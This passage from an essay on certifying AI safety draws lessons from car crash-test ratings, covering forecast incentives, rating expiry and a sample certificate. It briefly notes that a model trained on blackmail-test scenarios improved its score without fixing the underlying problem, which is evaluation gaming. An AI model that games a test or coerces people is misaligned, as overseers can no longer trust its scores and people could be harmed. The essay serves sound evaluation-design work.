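Regulators could easily spoil these incentives. Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous ability may do more damage than overestimating it, so a regulator might punish underestimates more heavily. Developers would then have a reason to forecast high every time, which would make the forecasts less informative. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the number, or penalizing developers who consistently overestimate. If a low forecast also helps a model get approved for release, developers will feel pressure to forecast low, and the two pressures may not cancel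 out. Someone other than the developer should choose which harms to forecast, because developers will pick the easy ones.

The biggest practical obstacle to checking the forecasts is probably that the data are private. Outsiders have only public conversations to work with, and they usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviors rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor working inside the company could check the forecasts without publishing anyone's conversations, but somebody would have to pay for the audit, and users might reasonably object to another organization reading what they wrote.

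Even a mediocre system can be useful if people can reliably predict when it will fail. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues imagine several self-driving systems that perform equally well on average. One fails mainly on winding roads, while another fails in a pattern that is hard to describe. An owner can keep the first car off winding roads, but has no similar way to avoid the second car's failures. Zhou and colleagues argue for deploying a system only under conditions where it is predictably safe. For example, a help desk could let an AI agent answer questions about deliveries but send every medical question to a person.

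### Crash tests and road deaths

Researchers have checked car safety ratings against real crash outcomes for decades. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by car insurers, rates side protection by driving a 1,500 kg barrier into the driver's side of a vehicle at 50 km/h. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, by Teoh and Lund of the IIHS, compared these ratings with US deaths from 2000 to 2009. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, it found that drivers hit on the left side were 70% less likely to die in vehicles rated "good" than in those rated "poor". The reductions were 64% for vehicles rated "acceptable" and 49% for those rated "marginal".

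All the vehicles in the study had side airbags, so the presence of airbags does not explain the relationship between ratings and deaths. The strongest predictor of death was how well the vehicle's structure kept the side from caving in. Once Teoh and Lund accounted for this, the injury measurements from the test dummies had no statistically significant link to deaths.

Carmakers had meanwhile redesigned their vehicles to do well in the test. The share of tested vehicles that earned a good rating rose from 17% in 2003 to 100% in 2010. The redesigns also improved safety on the road, because a stronger structure protects people in real crashes too. By contrast, training Claude on scenarios like the ones in its blackmail test changed the score without fixing much of the underlying problem. An AI evaluation would be more reliable when developers train models to pass it if the easiest way to pass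 were to make the model safer.

Crash ratings predict deaths best in crashes that resemble the test. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) examined a test in which part of a vehicle's front hits a barrier. In head-on crashes between rated vehicles, the driver's odds of dying were 74% lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor, with a confidence interval from 28% to 91%. In a broader set of crashes between similar vehicles, the estimated reduction was 34% and not statistically significant.

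A newer IIHS test covers crashes that involve only a front corner of the vehicle. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. That is much less than 70%, but federal data don't identify corner crashes, so the study had to include all frontal crashes. If corner crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the rating made no difference to the rest, a 12% overall reduction would mean about 48% fewer deaths in the crashes that the test imitates. AI harm rates get diluted in the same way when most real conversations are unrelated to the test.

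People who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully. To account for this, *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?* (Harless and Hoffer, 2007) compared versions of the same vehicle line that had received different ratings. The US government's frontal ratings still predicted deaths in passenger cars, with large differences between cars with five stars and cars with fewer. IIHS's frontal ratings predicted deaths for cars but not for trucks, although that sample was small.

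GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), an earlier check by Congress's auditors, was less favorable. GAO divided vehicles into fifths by their results in the government's frontal test, and only the worst fifth had a significantly higher death rate than the others. Blake and Morey's results for fund ratings were similar. GAO also compared the government's tests with carmakers' own tests of the same models. The star ratings matched only about half the time, and in 8% of cases they differed by two or more stars. The US National Academies point out that cost limits the program to one test per vehicle, and that the published scores don't show the resulting uncertainty.

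European car safety ratings have tracked real injury risk reasonably well. In *Developments in car crash safety*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analyzed 202,360 two-car crashes in Sweden using star ratings from Euro NCAP, the European car-rating program. The risk of death was 40% lower (±16 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower. An earlier study, *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, also found a strong overall relationship, though it may be weaker for individual models.

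A good rating also doesn't mean equal protection for everyone in the vehicle. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between side ratings and deaths among adults in the back seat. But only 172 of the passengers studied were in rated vehicles, and the study covered only fatal crashes, so it could have missed a real benefit.

Even with these limits, crash ratings have much better evidence behind them than AI safety scores do. Researchers can use a national record of every fatal crash, which carmakers don't control. A car's structure doesn't change after the sale, and a car can't recognize a crash test. AI companies could partly match the first advantage by reporting harms to a shared database, but the other two are harder to copy.

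### How a car's rating expires

A test can lose its value even if the product hasn't changed. GAO reported in 2005 that US crash scores had risen so far that buyers could see few differences between vehicles. Euro NCAP updates its tests every three years and lets old ratings expire. Its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) keeps a rating valid for the rest of the current three-year period and two more, or six to nine years in total. Euro NCAP's consumer page, *How to read the stars*, gives a limit of six years.

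Euro NCAP reviews each rating every year, and the carmaker has to confirm that the hardware and software are unchanged or that any changes still meet the requirements. If the carmaker doesn't confirm this, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating. The carmaker should report the changes in a redesigned version about four months before releasing it. Otherwise, Euro NCAP may assume that the old rating no longer applies.

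The program also publishes which variants of a car each rating covers. A variant within 10% of the tested car's weight needs no further data. If the difference is larger but no more than 20%, the carmaker can submit its own crash tests. Above 20%, it needs official tests. The new scores must be within 10% of the original scores and support at least the same overall rating.

AI regulators and certifiers could adopt the same structure, but they don't yet know where to set the limits. Engineers have a good idea of what an extra 100 kg does in a crash, but nobody has a comparable rule for changes to a model's instructions. Giving Claude a different name was enough to change its behavior. Until someone finds reliable limits, an AI certificate should expire soon after it is issued and list many changes that require a new test.

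### What a certificate should state

A useful certificate would let its reader work out what the evidence supports. The table fills one in for the imaginary help-desk agent.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, plus any fallback model that may answer instead |
| Configuration | Standing instructions, tools, permissions, filters and memory settings |
| Claim | Harm rate below 0.05% on ordinary help-desk requests until expiry |
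| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, other products, catastrophic misuse |
| Inputs | 10,000 requests drawn at random from clients' past conversations, none used in training |
| Scoring | The definition of harm, the judge and its measured error rate |
| Counts | 0 harmful answers out of 10,000, with one answer per request |
| Upper bound | 0.03% at 95% confidence, with a second figure if requests are related |
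| Selection | Three variants tested, and the winner retested on these new requests |
| Date and expiry | Tested March 2, 2026; expires June 2, 2026 |
| Void after | A change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or filters, a major change in users, or a serious incident |
| Forecasting record | 40 earlier forecasts, median error 1.6 times, 5 of them too low by more than 3 times; previous rates had a median error of 1.7 times |

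Most of this information already exists by the time a developer finishes testing. Kaur proposes a similar reporting template and says that filling it in mostly requires disclosure. Yet across nine public reports on advanced models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

The gap between 0.03% and the claimed 0.05% allows for some difference between March's requests and later ones, but the test alone can't show whether it allows for enough. The issuer's forecasting record helps because it shows how far earlier forecasts missed and how often they were too low. Given this record, a cautious reader might plan for a rate several times higher than the claim.

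The record needs to include forecasts for products that later failed or left the market. Fund companies can make their results look better by closing bad funds, and an issuer could do the same by dropping its worst clients. A new issuer will have no record and should write "none" in that entry. Its certificate may still describe a test accurately, but readers would have no evidence yet that its forecasts come true.
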